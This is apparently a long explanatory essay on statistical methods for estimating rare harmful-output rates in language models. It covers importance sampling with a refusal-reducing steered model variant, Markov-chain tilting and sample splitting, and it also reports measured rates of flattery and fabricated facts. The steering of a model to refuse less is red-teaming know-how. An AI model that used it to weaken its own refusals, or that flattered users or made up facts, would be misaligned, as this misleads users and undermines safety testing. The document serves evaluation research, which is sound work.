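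Owen has an example from project planning in which the same thing happens. A software project consists of ten tasks with random durations, and the question is how often it takes more than 70 days. Plain simulation gave 2 such cases in 10,000 runs. Owen first quadrupled the average duration of all ten tasks. The weights became so uneven that a single run had 43% of the total. To measure such unevenness, statisticians use the effective sample size,

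nₑ = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted samples that would give the same variance, if the weights were unrelated to the values being averaged. It equals n when all the weights are equal and is close to 1 when one weight dominates. Owen's 10,000 runs had an effective sample size of 4.9. Owen then quadrupled the mean durations of only the four tasks on the critical path, where any delay holds up the whole project. With 200,000 runs, this gave an estimate of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ with a standard error of 3.6 × 10⁻⁷, and the variance was about 1,200 times lower than with plain simulation. For a language model, the corresponding approach is to change only the opening of the reply, where the model either complies or refuses.

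### How many samples a proposal needs

The variance can overstate the number of samples required, because a few enormous and very improbable weights may account for most of it. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, found a criterion that is less sensitive to such weights. For a rare event, the required number is roughly e^D, where D is a Kullback–Leibler divergence:

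D = Σ p(x | harmful) × log [p(x | harmful)/q(x | c)]

D is the logarithm of the ratio of the ideal proposal's probability to the actual proposal's, averaged over the harmful completions that the model itself would write. If the tester uses the model as its own proposal, D is log(1/H) and e^D is 1/H, which is the order of magnitude of the number of samples that plain sampling needs.

The theorem shows that with n = e^(D+t) samples, the estimate's mean absolute relative error is at most e^(−t/4) plus twice the square root of the probability that the log-ratio exceeds D + t/2. With n = e^(D−t), the chance that the estimate reaches half of the true rate is at most e^(−t/2) plus twice the probability that the log-ratio is at or below D − t/2. Too few samples therefore usually produce an underestimate.

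In the 200-token example with Q = 0.5, e^D is about 110, while M/Q is about 6,000. As *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes, e^D can never exceed M/Q, and the gap between them can be arbitrarily large. The threshold is not sharp here, because the log-ratio has a standard deviation of 2.8, or a factor of 17 in either direction. Both measures grow exponentially with the number of altered tokens.

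A good proposal can keep the divergence small even for extremely rare events. A hundred tosses of a fair coin give at least 90 heads with a probability of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. If we instead toss a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and weight the results, e^D is about 5, and about 500 runs of a hundred tosses give a relative error of 10%. (Chatterjee and Diaconis also use this example, but they miscalculate the probability as about 10⁻⁴⁵ and the sample size as 10²⁸.) The biased coin works well because nearly all results from a fair coin with at least 90 heads have 90 or 91, and the biased coin produces both counts often.

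The theorem is a guide to orders of magnitude but doesn't give a usable sample size. Owen calculates that one version of it guarantees 95% confidence only with 6.55 × 10¹² times e^D samples. Computing D also requires knowing how the model's harmful completions are distributed, which is what the tester is trying to find out.

In *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) replaced the approximate threshold with an exact condition. As the event gets rarer, the ratio of the estimate to the truth converges to 1 if and only if n becomes large compared with p(x | harmful)/q(x | c) for nearly all the harmful completions the model would write. They also prove that a growing number of hits is necessary for this convergence but not sufficient. The proposal must cover the harmful completions typical of the model, and its hits may be of a different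 kind.

### A less safe variant as the proposal

Angell and colleagues built a proposal for language models by modifying the target model itself. Their procedure has five steps.

1. They create a less safe variant of the target by activation steering, which shifts the network's internal activations while it generates text, so that it refuses less often. This needs no retraining, and the strength of the shift is adjustable.
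2. At each token, they mix the variant's probabilities with the target's. This brings the proposal closer to the target.
3. After a set number of tokens, they switch to the target model for the rest of the reply. Every later token has a ratio of exactly 1 and adds nothing to the spread of the weights.
4. They choose the steering strength, the mixing share and the switching point by the cross-entropy method. It looks for the settings with the smallest divergence from the ideal proposal, which is the same D as in Chatterjee and Diaconis's theorem.
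5. For each request, they draw completions from the chosen proposal, have the judge label them, and average the weighted labels.

Nobody can sample from the ideal proposal, so in the fourth step Angell and colleagues generate completions under many randomly chosen settings and keep the harmful ones, weighted to match the target distribution. They then score each candidate setting by the weighted average log-probability it gives these texts, and the highest score is best. Scoring takes one forward pass per text and no new sampling.

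Stronger steering makes harmful replies more common but moves the proposal further from the target, so Q and M rise together. Angell and colleagues compared several steering strengths using 500 samples per request, and the one chosen by cross-entropy had the lowest squared error on all the models.

Other methods don't need such a proposal. The splitting method of Liu and colleagues samples only from the original model. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* reviews work by Wu and Hilton, who applied importance sampling to randomly drawn inputs and introduced a method that uses the model's internal activations.

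### How closely the estimates matched plain sampling

The main test used the five models and 313 harmful requests from the repeated-sampling experiment. Angell and colleagues chose the method's settings using a tenth of the requests, drew 1,000 weighted samples for each request, and compared the resulting estimates with reference estimates from 10,000 plain samples. Most were close. They report that 500 weighted samples are enough to estimate probabilities on the order of 10⁻⁴ and that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling. It also detected more of the risky requests, since 500 weighted samples gave a nonzero estimate for more requests than 1,000 plain samples.

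They also estimated how often Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B flattered the user or made up facts, using 20 harmless but leading questions for each behaviour. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer behaviour.

The reference estimate is itself imprecise, which limits what these comparisons can show. At a harm rate of 10⁻⁴, 10,000 plain samples contain one harmful completion on average. If they contain exactly one, the exact 95% interval runs from 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁴, so an estimate can be several times too high or too low and still agree with the reference. The 10- to 20-fold saving in samples is only the ratio of the 10,000 reference samples to the 1,000 or 500 weighted ones, so the true saving for a given accuracy could be larger or smaller.

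Angell and colleagues also left out every request for which the reference was zero. Based on their repeated-sampling results, this removes about 26% of the requests for Llama-3.1-8B, 73% for Phi-4 and 82% for Olmo. These requests have the rarest harmful replies, so importance sampling would be most useful for them. For one request to Phi-4, the method gave an estimate of 5.0 × 10⁻¹². At that rate, plain sampling would need about 200 billion completions to produce one harmful reply on average, so it is not a practical way to check the estimate.

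The method needs access to the model's weights for steering and to its token probabilities for computing the importance weights. The experiments covered only single replies from models without a separate reasoning stage. For a reasoning model, Angell and colleagues propose weighting the chain of thought and the answer together, which would keep the estimate unbiased without requiring the probability of the answer alone. But a chain of thought can be thousands of tokens long, so the importance weights would be stable only if the proposal changed very few tokens.

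### When the proposal misses a route to harm

An estimate as low as 5.0 × 10⁻¹² can mean either that harm is extremely rare or that the proposal found only harmful completions that the target almost never writes. For example, suppose a model can produce harmful replies in two ways. In route A it complies from the first word, and in route B it begins with a refusal and then complies anyway. A variant steered away from refusing would produce route A often and route B hardly ever. Suppose the probabilities are as follows.

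| | Under the model | Under the proposal | Importance weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 10⁻⁵ | 0.5 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Route B | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ | 100 |

For simplicity, all completions within a route have the same weight. The true harm rate is 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, and route B accounts for ten elevenths of it.

In 99.9% of runs, 1,000 samples from the proposal contain nothing from route B. The judge finds about 500 harmful completions, all from route A, and the tester reports a harm rate of about 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ with a standard error of 3 × 10⁻⁷. The stated error is 3%, but the estimate is about one eleventh of the true rate. In nearly all the remaining runs, a single completion from route B adds 100/1,000 to the estimate, raising it to about 0.1, some 900 times the true rate. The estimator is unbiased because these rare overestimates balance the underestimates in all the other runs. Its true standard error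 is 3 × 10⁻³, which is ten thousand times the value reported in most runs and about ten times the standard error of plain sampling with the same number of completions.

Under Beh and colleagues' condition, the sample would have to be much larger than 900,000, the value of p(x | harmful)/q(x | c) summed over route B. Plain sampling with 1,000 completions would usually find no harmful outputs, and the tester would report an upper bound of 0.3%, which is loose but correct.

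Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, prove a general version of this for a normally distributed variable that can be dangerously high or low. If values above 4 and below −3.6 are dangerous, the true probability of a dangerous value is about 1.9 × 10⁻⁴. A proposal centred on 4 gives about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, the probability of a value above 4 alone, because it produces a value below −3.6 only about once in 7 × 10¹³ draws. Arief, Huang and colleagues show that the estimate settles near this wrong value while the relative error calculated from the sample looks acceptable.

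Choosing the proposal by cross-entropy doesn't remove the danger, because the selection uses only harmful samples already drawn. Owen ran the method for ten rounds of 1,000 samples to estimate the probability that the larger of two independent normal variables exceeds 6. Either variable can exceed 6, but the proposal moved towards only one of them, so the estimate was about half the true value. In Angell and colleagues' procedure, a route to harmful output that every steered variant misses would not affect which variant they select.

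The usual diagnostics also fail in the two-route example. Hesterberg recommends checking that the average weight is close to 1, that the effective sample size is reasonably large, and that no small group of samples dominates the standard error. A typical run has about 500 harmless completions with weights near 2 and about 500 harmful ones with weights of 2 × 10⁻⁵, which gives an effective sample size of about 500. The missing route should lower the average weight by only 0.0001, far less than its random variation of about 0.03. The harmful completions contribute equally to the estimate, so none dominates. Hesterberg points out that weights can be unbounded in part of the rare-event region without the sample showing it, because the sample may contain nothing from that part.

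Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that the estimated variance is an unreliable test of convergence. For any tolerance, there is a sample size at which the estimated variance will probably have fallen below it, whatever the two distributions are, even if real convergence takes far longer. The sample sizes in their proof are astronomically large, so the theorem shows that the test can fail in principle more than it describes what happens in practice. They suggest checking instead whether the largest weight's expected share of the total is below a threshold of perhaps 1%. In the two-route example this share is about 0.2%, so the test would pass. They also give a counterexample with the same structure, in which a single outcome that the proposal rarely draws has about half of the target's probability.

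### Mixing in whole completions from the model

To limit the weights, the tester can draw each completion from the original model with probability a and from the proposal otherwise. The denominator of every weight is then the combined distribution, a p(x | c) + (1 − a) q(x | c), whichever source produced the text. Since the denominator is at least a p(x | c), no weight can exceed 1/a. Hesterberg calls the combined distribution a defensive mixture and generally uses values of a between 0.1 and 0.5.

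The cap limits the damage that a bad proposal can do. The variance is at most H/(na), so the estimate is never worse than plain sampling with a times as many completions. If the proposal is good, mixing costs little, because it raises M/Q by a factor of at most 1/(1 − a), or 11% when a is 0.1. (For a nearly perfect proposal this can still be a large relative increase in variance, since M/Q − 1 is then close to zero. *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling* (2014) makes a similar point and describes a correction by Owen and Zhou.)

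With a share of 0.1, the weight of a route B completion in the example falls from 100 to about 9. The true standard error falls to about 10⁻³, but 98.9% of runs with 1,000 samples still contain nothing from route B. In those runs, the tester would again estimate 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ with a tiny standard error. Mixing therefore doesn't make the usual standard error trustworthy at this sample size.

It does make a guaranteed interval possible, because each weighted label now lies between 0 and 1/a, so a × w(x)h(x) lies between 0 and 1. For each completion, the tester can record a 1 with that probability and a 0 otherwise. The records are independent and equal 1 with probability aH, so the exact Clopper–Pearson interval applies to them, and dividing its ends by a gives an interval for H. In the example, the records will nearly always be all zeros, and the upper bound is then 0.3% for aH and 3% for H.

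| 1,000 completions, true rate 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | Plain sampling | Proposal alone | Mixture with a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of seeing route B | 9.5% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| Usual estimate | 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| True standard error | 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.2 × 10⁻³ | 9.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Usual guaranteed 95% upper bound | 0.3% | no useful bound | 3% |

The guarantee is ten times looser than that of plain sampling, because it is no better than the hundred or so completions from the model would give alone. Certifying a harm rate below 10⁻⁶ this way takes about 3/(a × 10⁻⁶) judgements, or thirty million when the share a is 0.1. A better interval could reduce this number somewhat, but not much below three million, because of the coin-toss argument. A proposal that covers the important routes can make an estimate far more accurate, but it cannot certify that there are no others.

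Angell and colleagues' procedure instead mixes in the target at each token. If the target has a share a at every step, each token's ratio is at most 1/a, so the weight of a reply with T tokens can be as high as 1/aᵀ. With equal shares and 200 tokens, the cap is 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰. Switching to the target after 20 tokens lowers it to about a million. Mixing by token satisfies the support condition and may reduce the variance in practice, but it provides no useful guarantee. Adding whole completions from the target to the same proposal, with a share of at least 0.1, would cap the weights at 10 regardless of length.

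When testers know of several routes to harm, they can also give each one its own proposal distribution and sample from a mixture of them. Hesterberg did this in a study of a power company that might run out of oil in winter, when demand could exceed supply in one or more of three months. For estimating the probability of a shortage, a mixture of the original distribution and a single shifted one was about 12 times as efficient as plain sampling. A mixture with a separate component for each of the seven combinations of months was about 55 times as efficient. For a language model, the components could be variants of the model steered in different ways, but they would cover only the routes that testers had thought of.

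Missed routes are much less of a problem for lower bounds. Suppose the tester decides before sampling to replace every weight above 10⁻⁴ with 10⁻⁴. This can only lower the expected value of the weighted labels, so that value is at most H. Because the weighted labels now lie in a narrow range, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of bounded quantities, limits how far the estimate is likely to exceed its expected value. With 1,000 samples and 95% confidence, the margin is 3.9 × 10⁻⁶. A typical run of the original proposal in the two-route example gives an estimate of 1.0 × 10⁻⁵, so the tester can state that the harm rate is at least 6 × 10⁻⁶. This bound is valid whatever the proposal has missed. With the same budget, plain sampling produces no harmful outputs in 90% of runs, and its lower bound is then zero.

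## How do Markov chains sample rare completions?

Importance sampling needs a proposal that the tester can draw from directly. Physicists who study rare events often don't have one. Instead, they choose a score that rises as samples get closer to the event, define a distribution that favours high scores, and sample from it with a Markov chain. For a language model, the chain is a sequence of texts, each a random modification of the one before. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to a small model and estimated probabilities as low as 10⁻¹⁴.

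### The tilted distribution

Let s(x) be any number computed from a completion x, such as the average length of its words. The tilted distribution is

t(x) = p(x | c) × e^(λs(x)) / Z(λ)

When the tilt λ is 0, the tilted distribution is the model's own distribution. A positive tilt favours high scores, and a negative tilt favours low ones. Completions with equal scores keep their relative probabilities, so among completions with a given score, the tilted distribution matches the model's own. The normalising constant Z(λ) makes the probabilities add up to 1 and equals the average of e^(λs(x)) over completions drawn from the model.

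The biased coin in the earlier hundred-toss example is a tilted distribution. If the score is the number of heads and λ = ln 9, each head multiplies a sequence's probability by 9, which gives a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. Sampling is easy here because the tilt acts on each toss separately. But a text's score usually depends on the whole text, so drawing even the first token from the tilted distribution requires knowing, for each candidate token, the average of e^(λs(x)) over all its possible continuations. A Markov chain avoids this because it only compares two complete texts at a time.

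### Cutting and regrowing a completion

The standard recipe for such a chain is the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which Nicholas Metropolis and colleagues introduced in 1953 and W. K. Hastings generalised in 1970. At each step, a program proposes a new text x′ in place of the current text x. It accepts the proposal with probability

A = min(1, [t(x′) × g(x | x′)] / [t(x) × g(x′ | x)])

where g(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ from x. If it rejects the proposal, the chain stays at x, and x counts as a sample again.

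Under this rule, when the texts follow the tilted distribution, the chain moves between any two texts equally often in each direction. Suppose the ratio r in the formula is below 1. A chain at x proposes x′ and accepts it with probability g(x′ | x) × r, while a chain at x′ always accepts a proposal of x. The probability of being at x and moving to x′ is then t(x) × g(x′ | x) × r, which equals t(x′) × g(x | x′), the probability of being at x′ and moving to x. This property, called detailed balance, means that a chain whose texts follow the tilted distribution will keep following it. If the chain can also get from any text to any other, it approaches that distribution from any starting point, given enough steps.

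Dorman and colleagues propose new texts by cutting the current completion at a random position, keeping the beginning and having the model write a new ending. Call the beginning a, the old ending b and the new ending b′. The model writes b′ with probability p(b′ | a), and the reverse move would write b with probability p(b | a). For a given cut position, the ratio is therefore

[p(a) p(b′ | a) e^(λs(x′)) × p(b | a)] / [p(a) p(b | a) e^(λs(x)) × p(b′ | a)] = e^(λ(s(x′) − s(x)))

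The model's probabilities and Z(λ) all cancel. With a positive tilt, the program accepts every proposal that raises the score, and accepts one that lowers it by d with probability e^(−λd). The program doesn't need token probabilities, so it also works through an interface that returns only text, provided the interface can continue a given partial reply.

Dorman and colleagues' conference slides give an example that uses a readability score, which is higher for more difficult text. The prompt is "The sky is", and the current completion, "blue and cloudy. What day is it?", scores −3.86. The model regrows it as "blue, radiant and dazzling", which scores 2.26, so the program accepts it. The next proposal replaces "dazzling" with "cloudy" and scores 0.91. Its acceptance probability is 0.87, which corresponds to a tilt of 0.1. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and gets 0.94, which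 is above 0.87, so it keeps "dazzling".

The move comes from transition path sampling, a method for simulating molecules. *Correlation-Free Transition Path Sampling through Shooting Point Generation Guided by Committor Learning* (2026) describes it as a Markov chain over trajectories that connect two stable states, which avoids the long waits between rare transitions in an ordinary simulation. The cut in a completion corresponds to the "shooting point" from which the simulation runs again. In *Revisiting Shooting Point Monte Carlo Methods for Transition Path Sampling* (2024), the acceptance rules also account for how the program chooses this point, and the same issue arises with text. If completions vary in length and the program picks the cut uniformly along the current completion, the acceptance ratio gains a factor of the old length divided by the new length. The factor disappears if all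 completions have the same length or if the choice of cut doesn't depend on the current text. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) uses the same move to improve small models' reasoning and chooses the cut independently of the current text.

For convergence, *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* also requires the program to restart sometimes from the first token. The pseudocode of Dorman and colleagues always keeps at least one token of the completion, so a chain can never change its first token. This probably matters little in their experiment, because the prompt breaks off partway through the word "rhinoceros" and leaves little doubt about what comes next. But after a harmful request, the first token may largely determine whether the model refuses or complies. Allowing a cut before the first token would solve the problem.

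A different model can also write the new endings. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025), which uses Metropolis–Hastings to steer a model towards better answers, notes that the simple acceptance rule no longer holds in this case. The program then needs the probabilities of the old and new endings under both models. Dorman and colleagues suggest that this could still save computation, because a small model could write each ending token by token and the large model would need only one forward pass to score it.

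### From tilted samples back to the model's probabilities

A sample from the tilted distribution has an importance weight of Z(λ)e^(−λs(x)), since p(x | c) cancels here too. In the coin example, Z is 5¹⁰⁰, and a sequence with 90 heads has a weight of 5¹⁰⁰/9⁹⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁶. For a language model, Z(λ) is unknown and has to be estimated from the samples.

Averaging e^((λ′ − λ)s(x)) over samples at tilt λ estimates Z(λ′)/Z(λ). Z(0) = 1 because the model's own probabilities add up to 1, so the tester can start there and multiply the ratios through a series of increasing tilts to estimate Z at each one. Each ratio is accurate only if the two tilts often produce the same scores, so the tester samples at many tilts, close enough together that neighbouring distributions overlap. This method is called umbrella sampling.

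The multistate Bennett acceptance ratio, or MBAR, combines samples from all the tilts at once. Shirts and Chodera (2008) developed it for molecular simulations and experiments in *Statistically optimal analysis of samples from multiple equilibrium states*. For example, they combined 16 recordings of a DNA hairpin under different pulling forces. In a poorly sampled region, the error bars were less than a tenth the size of those from a single recording.

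Shirts (2017), in *Reweighting from the mixture distribution*, gives a simpler explanation of the method. Put all the samples in one pool and forget which tilt produced each of them. If N₁ samples came from tilt λ₁, N₂ from λ₂ and so on, the pool is a sample from a mixture of the tilted distributions in those proportions. (Dorman and colleagues print the shares as 1/Nₖ, but the formula of Shirts and Chodera uses Nₖ.) Define for each pooled completion

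v(x) = 1 / [N₁e^(λ₁s(x))/Z(λ₁) + N₂e^(λ₂s(x))/Z(λ₂) + …]

This is its importance weight relative to the mixture, divided by the size of the pool. The constants must satisfy one equation for each tilt:

Z(λⱼ) = Σ v(x) e^(λⱼs(x)), summed over the pool

A computer solves these equations together, because every Z also appears inside v(x). The equations determine the constants only up to a common factor, which the condition Z(0) = 1 fixes. The estimated probability of any event is the sum of v(x) over the pooled completions in which the event occurs. The event can be a high score or a harmful label from the judge, even though the chains ran without the judge.

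### A test on children's stories

Dorman and colleagues tested the method on TinyStories-8M, a model with a few million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. The main prompt was the opening of a story about a rhinoceros in a big forest, and every completion had 100 tokens. They used two scores, the logarithm of the completion's probability and the automated readability index, which estimates the age needed to understand a text from the average length of its words and sentences. An index of 1 corresponds to ages five to six, and 14 to a university student. Since the model is meant to write for children, very difficult text served as an example of unwanted output.

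For each score, one set of chains had positive tilts and another had negative tilts. Every chain started from an ordinary completion and passed through ten tilts of increasing size, with 40,000 steps at each. Increasing the tilt gradually, which is called annealing, makes the last text at one tilt a reasonable starting point for the next. The reported total of 400,000 samples per tilt implies ten chains in each direction. The eight million steps required about 4 × 10⁸ tokens, since a step regrows half a completion on average. For comparison, the researchers drew 4.2 million independent completions using about the same number of tokens.

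Before applying MBAR, they discarded the first 10% of each chain's steps at every tilt. This "burn-in" removes texts that still reflect the starting point. They also dropped every tilt at which the chains disagreed too much and added 200,000 independent completions to the pool. For confidence intervals, they used the bootstrap, which resamples the data repeatedly and measures how much the estimate changes. They resampled whole chains, because the steps within a chain are not independent, and repeated the analysis 100 times.

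The chains reached much further into the tails than direct sampling did. The same was true in nearly all cases for four other prompts, with half as many steps per tilt, but direct sampling reached further in one tail. In 4.2 million independent completions, an event with a probability of about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ occurs once on average. In their slides, Dorman and colleagues put the lowest estimates at 10⁻¹⁴ from about a million samples and call this a 10⁸-fold improvement over direct sampling. The lay summary of *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* gives eight million generations, which agrees with the number of steps in the paper. Direct sampling would need 10¹⁴ completions to expect one such event, so with eight million generations the improvement is closer to 10⁷-fold. Even that assumes the chains' estimate is about as accurate as one based on a single hit, which would have a relative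 error of 100%.

The error analysis gives some reason to doubt this. Dorman and colleagues compared estimates from the full chains with estimates from the first half of the steps at each tilt. Most changed little, but some in the tails changed by nearly as much as their final value. They conclude that longer chains could still change the tail results substantially, but that the order of magnitude is probably right. The comparison only weakly supports the claim about the order of magnitude, because a change as large as the final value means that the earlier estimate was either about twice as high or close to zero.

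The changes were also about as large as the half-widths of the confidence intervals, or slightly smaller. More chains would narrow the intervals but would not remove the bias from chains that are too short, so Dorman and colleagues recommend longer chains. These would require even more computation for a single prompt. One score already takes eight million steps, half the number of completions in Angell and colleagues' whole repeated-sampling experiment.

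### How much a long chain is worth

Successive texts in a chain share their beginnings, and after a rejection they are identical, so 400,000 steps contain much less information than 400,000 independent completions. Let ρₖ be the correlation between the scores of texts k steps apart. If σ² is the variance of the score, the variance of its average over n steps is approximately

(σ²/n) × (1 + 2ρ₁ + 2ρ₂ + 2ρ₃ + …)

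The factor in the second pair of brackets is the autocorrelation time. Dividing n by it gives the effective sample size, which here reflects correlation between samples instead of unequal weights. The same calculation works for several chains if n is their combined length (*A comparison of Markov Chain Monte Carlo algorithms for Bayesian inference*, 2026).

Suppose neighbouring texts have a correlation of 0.99, and the correlation falls to 0.99² after two steps, 0.99³ after three and so on. These terms add up to 99, so the autocorrelation time is 1 + 2 × 99 = 199. The 400,000 steps are then equivalent to about 2,000 independent samples. A standard error calculated as if the steps were independent would be too small by a factor of √199, or about 14.

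The usual error formula for MBAR assumes uncorrelated samples, so Shirts and Chodera keep only one sample per autocorrelation time. Dorman and colleagues instead account for the correlation by resampling whole chains. But with only ten chains, if just one has found an important kind of text, a resample has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of leaving that chain out.

Cut-and-regrow moves are likely to produce high correlations, especially near the start of a completion. In a 100-token completion, only about one proposal in twenty changes any of the first five tokens. Such a proposal also discards nearly all of the high-scoring text, so the program will usually reject it. Strong tilts make this worse. Dorman and colleagues often found chains stuck at a single text with an extreme score, and capped the readability index at 15 partly for this reason. They suggest parallel tempering, in which chains at different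 tilts occasionally swap their current texts, so a stuck chain can continue from a more ordinary text. Models that can fill in the middle of a text could also change the beginning while keeping the end.

A tilt can also be too weak. If a completion's score is d above the model's average, a tilt of λ makes it at most e^(λd) times as probable. To make it ten million times as probable, λd must be at least 16. Dorman and colleagues' rule of thumb is that the largest tilt should be around 10⁻ᵐ if the extreme scores are of the order of 10ᵐ. For a score of 15, this gives a tilt of 0.1 and a λd of only about 1.5, which is too weak for the rarest events.

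### Why a harm label gives the chain nothing to follow

The judge's label, h(x), is the obvious score for estimating a harm rate, but it doesn't help the chain find harmful completions efficiently. Tilting by h(x) multiplies the probability of every harmful completion by e^λ, so a large enough λ makes most of the tilted distribution harmful. But while the chain moves among harmless completions, every score change is zero and the program accepts every proposal, so the chain behaves exactly as it would with no tilt.

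If such a chain starts from a random completion, each of its texts is harmful with probability H, so the chance of finding any harmful text in n steps is at most about nH. With a harm rate H of 10⁻⁶ and 100,000 steps, that chance is at most about 10%, however strong the tilt. The judge also has to label every proposal, so the chain needs at least as many judgements as plain sampling to find its first harmful completion.

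A useful score must rise gradually from ordinary replies to harmful ones. Dorman and colleagues suggest a proxy, such as how many words in a reply indicate unsafe content. The proxy guides the chain, and the tester then uses the judge's labels in the MBAR estimate. The proxy plays much the same role as the proposal in importance sampling.

Their own experiment shows that a proxy can lead a chain to the wrong texts, since the texts with the highest readability scores were not sophisticated prose. Many repeated the same syllable dozens of times, which the index counted as very long words, and the model gave some of these texts high probabilities. Similarly, a strong tilt towards suspicious words might produce the same word over and over instead of a usable harmful answer.

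A proxy can also miss harmful completions that contain none of the listed words. The independent completions in the pool then offer some protection, as in a defensive mixture. In the TinyStories experiment, they made up about 200,000 of 7.2 million samples, or 2.8%, so no completion could have an importance weight above 36. But if all the tilts avoid some kind of harmful completion, only those 200,000 samples can include it in the estimate.

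### Unvisited regions and convergence diagnostics

To decide which tilts to discard, Dorman and colleagues used the Gelman–Rubin statistic, which compares several chains with the same target. If V is the variance of the chains' average scores and W is the variance of the scores within a chain, the statistic is approximately 1 + V/W for long chains. It approaches 1 as the chains come to agree, and the researchers rejected any tilt with a value of 1.1 or more. (Some definitions, including the one in *A comparison of Markov Chain Monte Carlo algorithms for Bayesian inference*, take the square root, which makes the same threshold looser.)

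*Revisiting the Gelman-Rubin Diagnostic* (2018) relates this statistic to the effective sample size. If each chain is worth m independent samples, V is about W/m, so the statistic is about 1 + 1/m. A value just under 1.1 corresponds to only about ten effective samples per chain, or a hundred for ten chains. These figures describe the accuracy of the average score, which may be a poor guide to the accuracy of a rare event's estimated probability.

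The statistic is most informative when the chains start far apart. *Convergence diagnostics for Markov chain Monte Carlo* (2019) explains that Gelman and Rubin's argument relies on starting points that are more spread out than the target distribution, so that the chains disagree until they have explored it. Dorman and colleagues started every chain from an ordinary completion of the model, so all the chains could stay in the same region and agree from the beginning. *Selected Topics in Statistical Computing* (2020) uses the term "pseudo convergence" for a chain that seems to have reached its target but hasn't. *Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning* (2024) notes that detecting this problem when all the chains are confined to one region takes some knowledge of the target distribution.

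Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, tested the method on events whose probabilities they could calculate accurately by other means. Each event was that a particular token appeared in a ten-token completion by GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters. They used a smooth score that was higher for texts in which the token was likely to come next. They ran ten chains at ten tilts and sampled 128,000 completions in total.

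| Token | Reference probability | Share of samples with the token | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| mere | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| atten | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| iminary | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 | 0 |
| sembly | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 | 0 |
| soDeliveryDate | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 | 0 |

For the three rarest tokens, the chains found no examples, so the estimate was zero. Yang and colleagues point out that chains can miss an event entirely while the Gelman–Rubin statistic stays at or below 1.1.

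This was a hard test for the method. Each chain took 1,219 steps per tilt, compared with 40,000 in the TinyStories experiment, and Yang and colleagues did not adjust the tilts to the event. The tilts seem to have been too weak, or the chains too short, since "mere" was only 1.7 times as frequent in the samples as under the model. Longer chains with stronger tilts might have found the rarer tokens. But a tester who didn't know the true probabilities could not have told from the diagnostic that these changes were needed.

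No diagnostic based only on the chains' output can fill this gap. Suppose the chains never visited or proposed a group of completions. The recorded texts, scores and labels would be the same whether or not those completions had extreme scores or the judge would label them harmful. Every statistic computed from those records, including the bootstrap interval, would also be the same, although the true probability of the event could be very different.

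The independent completions do limit how probable such a group can be. If none of the 4.2 million independent TinyStories completions has a score in some extreme range, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 7 × 10⁻⁷ on the probability of that range. An estimate of 10⁻¹⁴ is about seventy million times lower than this bound. It is only as reliable as the assumption that the chains found the main ways the model produces such texts.

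## What is gained by reallocating samples during generation?

A Markov chain revises complete texts and can take many steps to move far from its starting text. Splitting instead works during generation. At intervals, a program compares the unfinished completions, copies those that seem likely to become harmful, drops some of the others and adjusts the weights to keep the estimate unbiased. The model still samples every token from its ordinary probabilities. Splitting dates from the 1950s, according to *Central Limit Theorem for Adaptative Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting* (2015).

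### A small probability as a product of larger ones

Suppose every harmful completion has to pass through two earlier stages. One completion in 100 starts without a refusal. One in 100 of those has begun to give instructions by the fiftieth token, and one in 100 of these ends up harmful. The harm rate is then

H = 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶

A tester generates 10,000 openings, of which about 100 start without a refusal. The tester copies each of these about 100 times and has the model continue each copy independently. About 100 of the 10,000 copies reach the next stage, and repeating the process with those gives about 100 harmful completions. The estimate is the product of the three observed fractions. Each fraction has a squared relative error of about 0.0099, and these approximately add, so the estimate's relative error is about √(3 × 0.0099), or 17%. With 30,000 plain samples, which take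 at least as much generation, the tester would expect 0.03 harmful completions and a relative error of about 580%.

The error is 17% only if all completions at a stage have the same chance of reaching the next one. If their chances differ, the error is larger, because copies share a beginning that makes them all more or less likely to succeed. Copying also helps only if the beginning of a completion carries some information about its ending, so it would gain nothing in the earlier coin-toss case.

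*Unbiased simulation of rare events in continuous time* (2021) describes this method, multilevel splitting, and credits Amrein and Künsch with a proof that the product is unbiased. Good stages are hard to choose in advance, so adaptive versions, which appeared in the 2000s, choose them during the run. *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues, 2015) constructs an adaptive estimator that is unbiased whatever score the program uses to rank the samples.

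### Weighted Ensemble on four partial completions

Liu and colleagues adapted a related method called Weighted Ensemble, which Huber and Kim introduced in 1996 to simulate how proteins bind. Weighted Ensemble doesn't require stages that every harmful completion passes through. The program keeps a fixed number of partial completions, whose weights add up to 1, and repeats four steps.

1. **Extend.** The model adds a few tokens to each partial completion. The weights stay the same.
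2. **Bin.** The program sorts the texts into groups, called bins, by some feature that may be related to how they will end.
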